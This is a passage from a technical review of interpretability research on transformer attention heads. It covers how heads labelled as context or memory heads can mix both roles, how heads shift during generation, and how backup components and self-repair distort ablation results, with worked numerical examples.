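London: C₃ / (exp(C₂) + T − 1)

Warsaw: exp(C₂) · C₄ / (exp(C₂) + T − 1)

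In the first column of the table, where the intact model answered "London", London's logit falls from 0.37 to 0.07 and Warsaw's rises from 0.32 to 0.47. The second head has become a fact memorizer even though its own weights did not change.

This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Warsaw wins after the removal whenever exp(C₂)·C₄ is greater than C₃. Any model of this form that recalls facts correctly meets that condition, because otherwise a filler word would beat the right answer on ordinary factual prompts.

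Suppose someone labels both heads as context heads in the intact model and deletes both to get the parametric answer. Deleting the second head removes the only component that stores "Warsaw", so the model's answer becomes random. Deleting only the first head would have worked. Li and colleagues use this case to argue for JuICE, which records the heads' outputs before it intervenes.

Scaling the second head by any positive factor, instead of deleting it, doesn't change the answer because it multiplies both logits equally. In a large model, where other components also contribute to the logits, scaling a mixed head can change the answer, but only through the difference between its two contributions. In this example, scaling the first head down by a little over 8% weakens C₁'s effect enough to change the answer from London to Warsaw. A gap between the two sides wider than 7.39 to 6.27 would require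 a larger reduction.

### Whether training can produce such a head

Li and colleagues also argue that gradient descent can learn the second head from scratch, with both of its matrices starting at zero. This result needs much stronger simplifications than the existence proof:

- The first layer is fixed and already tags each word perfectly.
- Attention is linear, which means that the model uses the raw scores as weights and skips the softmax.
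- All embeddings, tags and unembeddings are exactly orthogonal, and the unembeddings stay fixed.
- Each fact appears once in the data, and each filler word is the correct induction answer once.

The argument follows two gradient steps on the whole dataset. The first step builds the output-value matrix. Attention is still spread evenly, so every word in the prompt contributes to the update, but "Poland" appears only with "Warsaw", whereas any given filler word appears with many answers. The entry linking "Poland" to "Warsaw" therefore grows much more than those linking fillers to "Warsaw". The second step builds the key-query matrix. Reading "Poland" now makes "Warsaw" more likely, so the gradient increases attention to "Poland". The same two steps also train the head to find and copy the word after the query word.

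The proof has a gap at the start. Under linear attention, a key-query matrix of zeros gives every position a weight of zero. The head's output is then zero, neither matrix gets a gradient, and training never begins. The proof instead gives every position a weight of 1/T, as softmax would. Adding a fixed 1/T to each linear weight would repair this, so the idea seems sound, but the result doesn't follow from the model as defined.

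The learned matrices also contain some extra entries. For example, they link the tag for "the previous word was 'Poland'" to "Warsaw" as strongly as they link "Poland" itself to "Warsaw", so the head also attends to the word after the subject. Li and colleagues consider this harmless in their setting.

Experiments by Bietti and colleagues support this order of learning. They trained a two-layer model with softmax attention to copy characters and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps. The second layer's output matrix could learn its associations while attention was still spread evenly, but the attention matrices learned nothing until that output matrix had started to learn.

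Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary training "encourages superposition", but their model's architecture requires it. The second layer has a single head and no MLP, so that head has to do both tasks or the model fails at one of them.

### When facts can be stored elsewhere

Bietti and colleagues' full model has a feed-forward layer, a simple linear version of an MLP, after the second head. Their data imitated Shakespeare's text one character at a time, except that a few trigger characters were each followed by the same character throughout a sequence, chosen afresh for each sequence. The model could learn the general letter patterns during training but had to copy the characters that followed triggers from the prompt. When the triggers were fixed, a two-layer transformer predicted the copied characters with over 99% accuracy, and a one-layer model with about 55%.

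In the solution Bietti and colleagues wrote down, the feed-forward layer stores the general patterns and the attention heads do the copying. The trained model approximated this division but departed from it late in training. The researchers suspect that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the copying head's output. With fixed triggers, the copying head worked only after those triggers, so even this head relied on something memorized.

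Letter patterns are an easy case for the feed-forward layer because they depend only on the current character. Recalling "Warsaw" requires information about Poland to reach the end of the prompt, so some head has to carry it there. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang and Lee, 2026) shows that this head need not store the fact. The prompt to their one-layer model contains pairs that share an unstated relation, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new subject. An MLP that already stores the facts supplies the answer, and the model only has to learn where to attend. Huang and Lee prove that fine-tuning achieves this with far fewer examples than there are stored facts. But they built the MLP's memory by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would put the facts there.

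*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats where a transformer stores facts as a question of capacity. In its experiments, small transformers answered every question correctly as long as their total parameter count grew in proportion to the number of facts, and attention parameters could substitute for MLP parameters. Li and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which attention has to store everything. Large language models have big MLPs and hundreds of heads, so they don't have to combine copying and recall in one head. Most of Makou and colleagues' small transformers that learned both tasks used the heads for copying and the MLPs for memory.

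### One function spread over two heads

Labels can also fail when a function needs several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* analyzes a toy model that learns rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". One head can't follow both rules by attending to the 0, because it would write the same thing whether the current token was 1 or 2.

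Two heads can do it together. The first always attends to the current token and predicts as if a 0 had appeared, so it promotes 4 after every 1. The second attends to the 0 if there is one and writes nothing. If there isn't, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output. With an invented strength of 3 logits, their contributions to token 4 are:

| Prompt ending in 1 | First head | Second head | Sum |
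|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Contains no 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Removing the second head would make the model predict 4 after every 1. Someone who tested only prompts with a 0 would miss this and conclude that the first head implements the rule and the second does nothing. In trained models, each head implements a share of the rules, and the division between heads is less neat than it is here.

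Anthropic had presented this model as an example of attention head superposition, in which a model implements more attention functions than it has heads by spreading them across several heads. After working out the algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that the name fit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a clearer example. A model had to reproduce five attention functions with two heads, and it learned to overlap them in a regular geometric pattern. This tended to happen only when each function's OV weights were sparse.

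*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary results that they regard as moderate evidence for superposition in a real language model. They approximated attention layers of an 18-layer transformer with 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They also found that features for continuing repeated sequences relied mainly on heads already known to do this, so some heads do have recognizable functions.

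Li and colleagues' construction proves that one head can serve both context and memory, and their training argument makes it plausible that a model could learn such a head, but neither shows how common these heads are in large models. The theory does indicate what to measure in a labeled head. Elhelo and Geva's tables of what a head writes for each input token could give estimates of C₃ and C₄, and the head's attention scores on conflict prompts could give estimates of C₁ and C₂. Li and colleagues did not estimate these constants for the heads that reversed in Gemma, so it remains unknown whether those heads work like the one in their theory.

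## Observation of heads over ordinary text and during generation

The experiments described so far mostly used prompts, such as a false sentence about a capital, written to bring out one behavior. Researchers can also record what a model's heads do as it processes a broad sample of text or generates its own. The studies below didn't set the prompt against the model's memory, so they can't show which heads determine the output when the two conflict. But they can show whether a head does more than its label covers and how consistently it behaves.

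In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. They trained networks that break an attention layer's output into features, directions that each tend to stand for one concept, and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. A polysemantic head can still rely on context alone or memory alone in all its roles, so the 90% is not an estimate of how many heads mix the two.

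### Two ways for a narrow label to be wrong

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to end a line. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and re-wrapped it at a fixed width of between 15 and 150 characters. One early-layer head attends from each line break to an earlier one and helps the model measure the line. "Line-width head" is a good name for it on such text.

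In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) then looked at the same head on a broad sample of text, using a tool that displays where a head attends, and found two more behaviors. When Claude's tokenizer splits a number, such as "1776" into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same when the tokenizer splits a word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". These two behaviors and the original one covered most of the examples the researchers saw.

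The head may process the three cases in the same way even though they look different to a person, so the researchers collected its query vectors, key vectors and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, since vectors can differ along directions that don't affect attention, or separate only along directions that PCA leaves out. As a stronger test, they suggest replacing the head with three heads that each have one of the behaviors and checking whether the three together reproduce its output.

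Their account of the years behavior was also incomplete. The examples suggested that the behavior applied to every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor an analysis of the features had revealed this limit.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the same model answers multiple-choice questions, such as which year the Second World War ended, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Some heads selected the answer by attending to the option that earlier layers had marked as correct and copying its letter. The researchers named heads for their role on the prompt under study and warned that they didn't expect this to be the heads' only role.

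None of the examples from broad text that activated the answer-selection head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model judged the sentiment of a text or followed a dialogue between two speakers. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters. In the examples that Luger and colleagues analyzed, the OV circuit always copied what the head attended to. The QK circuit matched a sign that the model was about to produce relevant content with the content that the model had marked as relevant.

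They found further support in the weights. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them as much the same. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a years feature were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head performs one general operation. They aren't fully convinced, because they analyzed only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to test on the rest.

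A label from a narrow task can thus miss a head's unrelated functions, as "line-width head" does, or name one case of a broader function, as "answer-selection head" seems to. Missing unrelated functions is the more serious error for context heads. A head that copies "London" because it generally copies relevant content is still a context head, but not exclusively one if it also recalls authors or languages on other prompts. A test on capitals alone would not reveal that recall.

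A third head in the study fits neither label well. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all of them were in one country, although one was foreign. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time. In its QK circuit, a country's query vector points away from the key vectors of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is almost orthogonal to those of other cities (+0.01). The head therefore uses knowledge from training about where cities are to select which part of the prompt to attend to.

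On the Poland prompt, a head like this might attend from the second "Poland" to "London" because London isn't Polish. Luger and colleagues didn't test this, but the example shows how a head can depend on both context and memory without recalling any answer, since the memorized knowledge only directs its attention.

The same head also shows that attention patterns can mislead, because a meaningful connection can look meaningless from the tokens alone. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

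These case studies describe what heads read and write, but not how much the model's answers depend on them. Ablation tests that dependence, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions can show that the head matters without showing which function mattered.

### Retrieval heads from one token to the next

Models write their answers one token at a time, and a head may be active for only some of those tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a sentence giving a random string as "the magic word" in a long text and asked the model for the word. The model couldn't have learned the string in training, so it had to copy it. At each generated token, every head got a score:

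S = 1 if the token the head attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the token the model generates; otherwise S = 0

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads scored 1 at each step, and 238 did so at least once. The researchers compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list of the 20 that retrieve most often on average. They used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap with the fixed 20 was 0.35, and the overlap between the active heads at one step and the next was 0.28.

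An overlap of 0.35 is not as low as it sounds, because 13 active heads can overlap by at most 0.65 with a list of 20. The overlap fell further when Lin and colleagues lengthened the list. Their figures imply that a broad fixed list includes most of the active heads, although they concluded from the drop that even a broad list misses most of them. The active heads and the fixed list together contain at least as many heads as the list alone, so the average number of shared heads is at least the overlap multiplied by the length of the list, assuming that all the averages cover the same steps.

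| Length of fixed list | Average overlap | Highest possible | Active heads on the list (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.351 | 0.65 | at least 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.211 | 0.26 | at least 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.13 | at least 12.4 |

So at least 95% of the active heads at an average step were among the top 100. The same calculation gives at least 89% for each of the other four models. The active heads change from token to token, but nearly all come from a stable pool.

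A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a head has changed its function. A head that copies city names isn't needed while the model writes "The capital of". Because the score is all or nothing, a small shift in attention can change it. Suppose a head gives 0.36 of its attention to the right token and 0.35 to another. If those two figures swap, its score drops from 1 to 0, although the head is doing almost the same thing.

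A graded measure gives more stable results. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, looked for the heads that need access to the whole prompt, so that a model could store less of it for the others. They scored each head by its highest attention to any single position in the prompt, leaving out the start and the most recent tokens. They ranked the heads over the whole answer and checked how well scores at single steps predicted that ranking. The rank correlation averaged 0.58 at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 one step later, at the first generated token.

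Programming tasks were an exception. Their first five or so generated tokens were mostly formatting, and the correlation was only 0.41 at the first token, rising to 0.77 at the first token with content. Go and Park conclude that the active heads change mostly between the prompt and the answer and at formatting tokens, and stay fairly stable across tokens with content.

Yu and colleagues based the original labels on head scores at the last token of the prompt, which is the right place to measure if the next token is the city. But after they scaled the memory head, the model usually wrote "The capital of Poland is" before naming a city, and by then the important heads may have been different.

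Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the active heads. At each step they ran the model normally, noted which heads scored 1, masked those heads and ran the step again. Llama 3.1 8B then almost always failed to reproduce the string. Masking the same average number of heads, taken from the fixed list or at random, caused failures only for some text lengths and positions. They call the active heads irreplaceable because accuracy collapsed even though other heads partly compensated.

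However, the comparison favors the active heads. Removing the active heads takes out every head that is reading the right token at that moment, while removing the fixed list leaves some of them in place. It also removes more heads at the steps where more are active, and a single wrong character counts as a failure. The experiment shows that the heads reading the right token are jointly necessary, which attention patterns alone could not establish. It doesn't show that each one is irreplaceable, or that removing all 100 heads in the pool would do less damage.

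Their last experiment tested whether choosing heads at each step helps in practice. Retrieval-augmented generation normally gives a model outside documents. Here the text was already in the prompt, but the researchers hid it until the model seemed unsure, then revealed only the parts that five heads attended to most. A small network predicted the best five heads at each step from the model's internal state. The table compares these predicted heads with five fixed retrieval heads and five fixed random heads on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the reply and the right answer.

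| Model | Chosen at each step | Fixed retrieval heads | Fixed random heads | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.305 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.111 | 0.233 |

Choosing heads at each step helped Llama 3.1 8B noticeably, helped three other models slightly and hurt Llama 3.2 3B. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the gain depended on using five heads. With ten, the scores were 0.388 for heads chosen at each step, 0.377 for fixed retrieval heads and 0.371 for fixed random heads. So the fixed labels provide most of the benefit in most of these models.

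Lin and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.2 3B is an exception because it has fewer heads, each of which may have to do several jobs. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected something similar about Gemma 2 9B. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* takes the opposite view, that each head has more functions in larger models. None of these experiments varied model size alone, so they can't show which view is right.

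### How a head divides its attention

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to attention sinks such as the first token. Oskin interprets this as what heads do when no other token is relevant to them. A quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for more than a fifth of the tokens, so many heads are regularly idle.

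He sorted the rest of the attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token, reading 17 to 64 tokens back, or reading an earlier copy of the current token. In the median head, the top operation accounted for only 23% of the attention outside the sinks. By this measure, one head was close to pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

Many of the twelve categories are just distances, which weakens the apparent case against simple labels. A head that always finds the relevant name, whether 5 or 500 tokens back, would count as diffuse even though it does one thing. The answer-selection head in Claude might look diffuse for this reason. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as almost purely local, while 674 still mixed nearby and distant reading. How specialized a head appears therefore depends a good deal on the categories.

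Some heads had a recognizable, repeatable role. Oskin picked 16 heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token using half of the text, then repeated the selection on the other half. Thirteen heads were the same both times. He then predicted each next token by copying whatever had followed the earlier copy these heads attended to. Adding this to a simple word-based forecast raised agreement with the model's own prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. The best rule that chose the earlier copy without using attention raised it by 0.96 points. This is good evidence of a stable copying role, at least in novels, but Oskin didn't ablate these heads to see whether the model relied on them.

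### A head's average behavior and what the prompt adds

A head that attends from "is" to "London" may be responding to this particular prompt, or it may do so whenever those two words appear. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, separate the two. From a large body of text, they calculate how much attention a head usually pays from one word to another, and what it usually reads from each word. These averages predict the head's output on a new prompt. The difference between its actual output z and the prediction ẑ has two parts:

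z − ẑ = Σ (A − Â) v + Σ Â (v − μ)

The sums run over the words in the prompt. A is the head's actual attention to a word, and Â is the predicted attention. The vector v is what the head reads from the word in this prompt, and μ is what it reads from that word on average. The first part is large if "London" gets more attention than usual. The second is large if "London" carries information from this prompt, for example because an earlier head has marked it as the city named after "is".

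The researchers' ranking of GPT-2 small's heads on web text shows why it would be wrong to equate the predictable part with memory and the rest with context. The 20 heads that deviated most from their averages included three induction heads and five that copy names, two of which, L9H6 and L9H9, had promoted "Google" in the iPhone prompts. Five others in the top 20 transmit a token's position in the text, which is specific to the prompt but is not an answer.

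Heads that attend to the previous token ranked near the bottom, because their output, averaged over many texts, reflects which words tend to follow which. Yet induction heads can't copy without them, much as the second head in Li and colleagues' toy model can't copy without the first. L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened to make GPT-2 small stop repeating falsehoods, were also outside the top 20.

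Adler and colleagues also tested whether heads that deviate strongly can make a model perform a task. For each task, they chose ten heads in Gemma-2-2B by the size of their deviation and ten by patching, which measures a head's effect on the answer. The two groups shared only two or three heads. The researchers then added each group's combined average output to prompts that contained no examples of the task. For turning verbs into the past tense, the heads chosen by deviation produced the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 47% for those chosen by patching. For naming a country's capital, the task that most studies of context and memory heads have used, the heads chosen by deviation were right 1% of the time, compared with 91% for those chosen by patching. On that task, observing which heads behaved unusually did not identify the ones that could produce the answer.

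## What happens elsewhere when a head is removed

Suppose a head adds 3.0 logits to "Warsaw", but ablating it lowers Warsaw's logit by only 1.2. Other components must have made up the remaining 1.8. Measuring the head by ablation alone would understate its contribution by more than half. It would also rank the head below one that adds 1.5 logits without such compensation, because removing that head lowers the logit by the full 1.5. A search for memory heads by ablation could therefore miss the strongest one.

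Compensation affects some labeling studies more than others. Li and colleagues ranked heads by removing them one at a time, so they could have missed some whose loss other heads made up for. The gradient score that Jin and colleagues first used avoids this problem because it doesn't involve removing heads, but it can't detect a head that contributes only after another is removed.

The missing 1.8 logits could arise in two ways. A backup component might write nothing while the head is active, then promote "Warsaw" once the head is removed. Or a component might lower Warsaw's logit in response to the head's output, and stop when that output is gone. The table gives the contributions to Warsaw's logit in each case.

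| | Head | Other component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Opposition, intact model | 3.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| Opposition, head removed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In both cases, the head's direct effect is 3.0 and removing it lowers Warsaw's score by 1.2. To tell the cases apart, one has to remove the other component from the intact model. This changes nothing if that component is a backup, and raises Warsaw's score by 1.8 if it is an opponent.

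### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the effect while tracing how GPT-2 small names the recipient of a gift. In one example, Mary and John visit a store and John hands over a drink, so the model should answer "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it. Two of them, L9H6 and L9H9, also copied "Google" in the iPhone prompts.

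The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. To their surprise, Mary's lead over John fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that affected the answer directly and found several that had contributed little before. They kept eight and named them backup name movers.

Of the eight heads, four behave much like the original name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mostly to "John". Wang and colleagues included a head if its effect passed a 2% cutoff, which they admit was arbitrary.

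The removal also weakened the opposition from L10H7 and L11H10, which normally lower the logit of the copied name. L11H10 lowered it less, and L10H7 began to raise Mary's logit slightly. The first experiment on self-repair thus included examples of both cases in the table.

### The Hydra effect during factual recall

Name movers copy from the prompt, so they resemble context heads. McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation when a model recalls facts. They used 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and left out the dataset's false statements. They gave these prompts to Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

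"The Hydra Effect" plots examples in which ablating an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the answer. The title refers to this response. In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the leading answer, which the paper calls erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Attention accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

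In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing something that adds 3.0 logits would lower the logit by only 0.9. At layer 23, in the same range, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that gradient descent may occasionally break components by accident, which would also make redundancy useful during training.

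Removing a whole attention layer, though, removes many heads at once, which disturbs the model much more than removing one. The 70% figure therefore can't be applied to a single memory head.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and then repeated the experiment with models from several other families. They define the quantity as

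self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

For the head in the opening example, this gives −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8.

Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so the researchers compared models on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair was common in the later layers of every model, but it was only partial, so removing a head still hurt performance on average.

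The results were erratic on individual tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect hardly predicted how much removing the head would hurt performance. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Ablation scores therefore can't be corrected by a constant factor, such as the 2.5 that turns 1.2 into 3.0, even for a single head.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. One is LayerNorm, the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream before it computes the logits. The model divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. A head that helps the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the result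 is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose Warsaw's logit is 12.0 and S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is +0.6 and the second is 1.05 × (−3.0) = −3.15, so the logit falls by 2.55 instead of 3.0. The difference of 0.45 logits is self-repair, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Across many layers, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average. The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced S on all the tokens examined, while replacing the head's output with output from other text reduced S on 91% of them.

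Rescaling is less of a problem for knowledge conflicts than one might expect from the 30% figure. It multiplies the logits of "Warsaw" and "London" by the same factor, so apart from the effect of a small constant term, it can't change which city the model chooses. A study that measures only Warsaw's logit would still count the rescaling as repair.

The other mechanism is anti-erasure, the opposition case in the table. If a later neuron subtracts 1.8 from Warsaw's logit because the head has added 3.0, removing the head also removes the subtraction. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the MLPs' response to a few neurons of this kind. In Llama 7B, on more than 40% of the tokens, the neuron that compensated most among the last layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect.

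Those neurons vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes mostly cancelled out. So a list of neurons that oppose a head on questions about capitals might be of little use on other questions.

Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup heads are a separate kind of head. On general text, GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes copy names while the primary ones are in place. The backups also begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the primary heads normally read. Perhaps several heads can do the same task, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that it is done. Rushing and Nanda consider this speculative and list evidence against it, including that induction heads did not seem to be subject to self-repair. They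 call this observation anecdotal, but it matters for context heads because induction heads copy "London" after a repeated "is".

### Ranking heads again after a removal

A backup that does nothing in the intact model is hard to detect there. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that it can be impossible to detect with any score based on activations, gradients and ablation effects. They construct a case in which all three are identical for a backup and an irrelevant component until the primary component is removed.

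Their method therefore measures every candidate twice:

score = (effect of removing it once the primary heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

The effect is the size of the change in the model's logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. The score is the increase in this effect between the two measurements, so a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8, while an important head whose effect is 0.9 both times scores zero.

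Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best other score from the intact model and 0.60 for ordinary single ablation, which was barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

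The result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much their removal disturbs the model. The researchers found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. With those sets as the primary heads, the average AUC was 0.40. LayerNorm doesn't explain the result either, because holding the normalization fixed raised the AUC to 0.98.

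The backups also have a real effect on the output. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, Mary's lead fell by a further 0.57. This is better evidence than a rise in direct effect alone, because it shows what happens when the rise can't occur.

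The 0.94 should be discounted somewhat because Wang and colleagues had found the eight backups by looking for heads that mattered after the name movers were gone, and the new method uses a similar criterion. The top of the ranking also mixed backups with other heads, giving an average precision of 0.56. On other mechanisms, the score agreed in direction with a separate measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

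The researchers also used the method to complete partial sets of induction heads in eight other models. The heads it selected worked better than random heads in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. For now, the method is well supported for one circuit in one small model and is a promising way to search elsewhere.

### Opposition that was already there

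Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one already respond to it in the intact model, with a fixed strength, rather than switching on to replace what is missing. Ablation changes the signal they receive, and they respond to it as before.

Testing this requires weakening a component gradually, because a single deletion can't distinguish a steady response from a sudden one. The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

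Suppose that the core has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Setting it to any value v then amounts to a dose λ of the original signal:

m = (a + a′) / 2

Δ = a′ − a

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the core as it was, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At 0 it sits at the midpoint, where it doesn't indicate whether the statement is true or false. The proposed law for a later component's contribution to the correct verdict is

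E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. The researchers call a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

Take a core with activations of 4 and −2, so that m = 1 and Δ = −6. Setting it to zero might seem to remove its signal, but zero is not the midpoint, and the dose is 2(1 − 0)/(−6) ≈ −0.33. For a later component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the law gives:

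| Core set to | Dose λ | Later component's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| −2 (partner's value) | −1 | 1.50 |

The component follows the same straight line throughout, but someone who compared only the intact model with zero ablation would see it go from −0.5 to +0.83 and conclude that it had switched on to replace the core. A quarter of that rise occurs because zero ablation pushes the core past the midpoint, towards the opposite verdict, and not because the core's signal is lost.

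On the partner statement, where the core's normal activation is −2, the same zero ablation gives a dose of +0.33, which leaves a third of the signal in place. The two errors cancel in an average over both statements, but a study that tested only one kind of prompt would still contain its error.

Other ablations have the same problem. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but a pair with a small contrast can receive an extreme dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement. A prompt with the same verdict changes almost nothing, while one with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1.

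The researchers tested the law on 81 later components, each a single neuron or a single direction within a head or MLP. They chose components that promote or suppress tokens related to truth and falsity. γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model.

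The researchers also measured, from the weights alone, how closely the direction the core writes matches the direction each later component reads. Ranking the components by this match correlated with ranking them by the size of γ, at 0.55 to 0.82. These correlations would be hard to explain if ablating the core created the coupling. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

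Ahmad and colleagues then studied Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small. They varied the outputs of heads L9H6 and L9H9 between their values on a sentence and their values on the same sentence with the names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and could respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative γ. Five of those seven were backup name movers.

L10H7, the copy suppressor, had a much stronger γ (−0.89) than the strongest backup (−0.13). L10H1 and L10H6, two of the four backups that most resemble name movers, didn't measurably respond. The remaining exception, L11H10, had a curved response because it depends on L10H7. When the researchers varied L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight.

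The law is a good approximation within a narrow range. The doses used to test it lie between those used to fit it, and joining neighboring measurements predicted the results better than the fitted line did. Beyond a full reversal of the signal, the responses level off and the law fails. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, and the components in the main test were parts of heads and MLPs rather than whole heads. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a component could be inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, which their experiments don't rule out.

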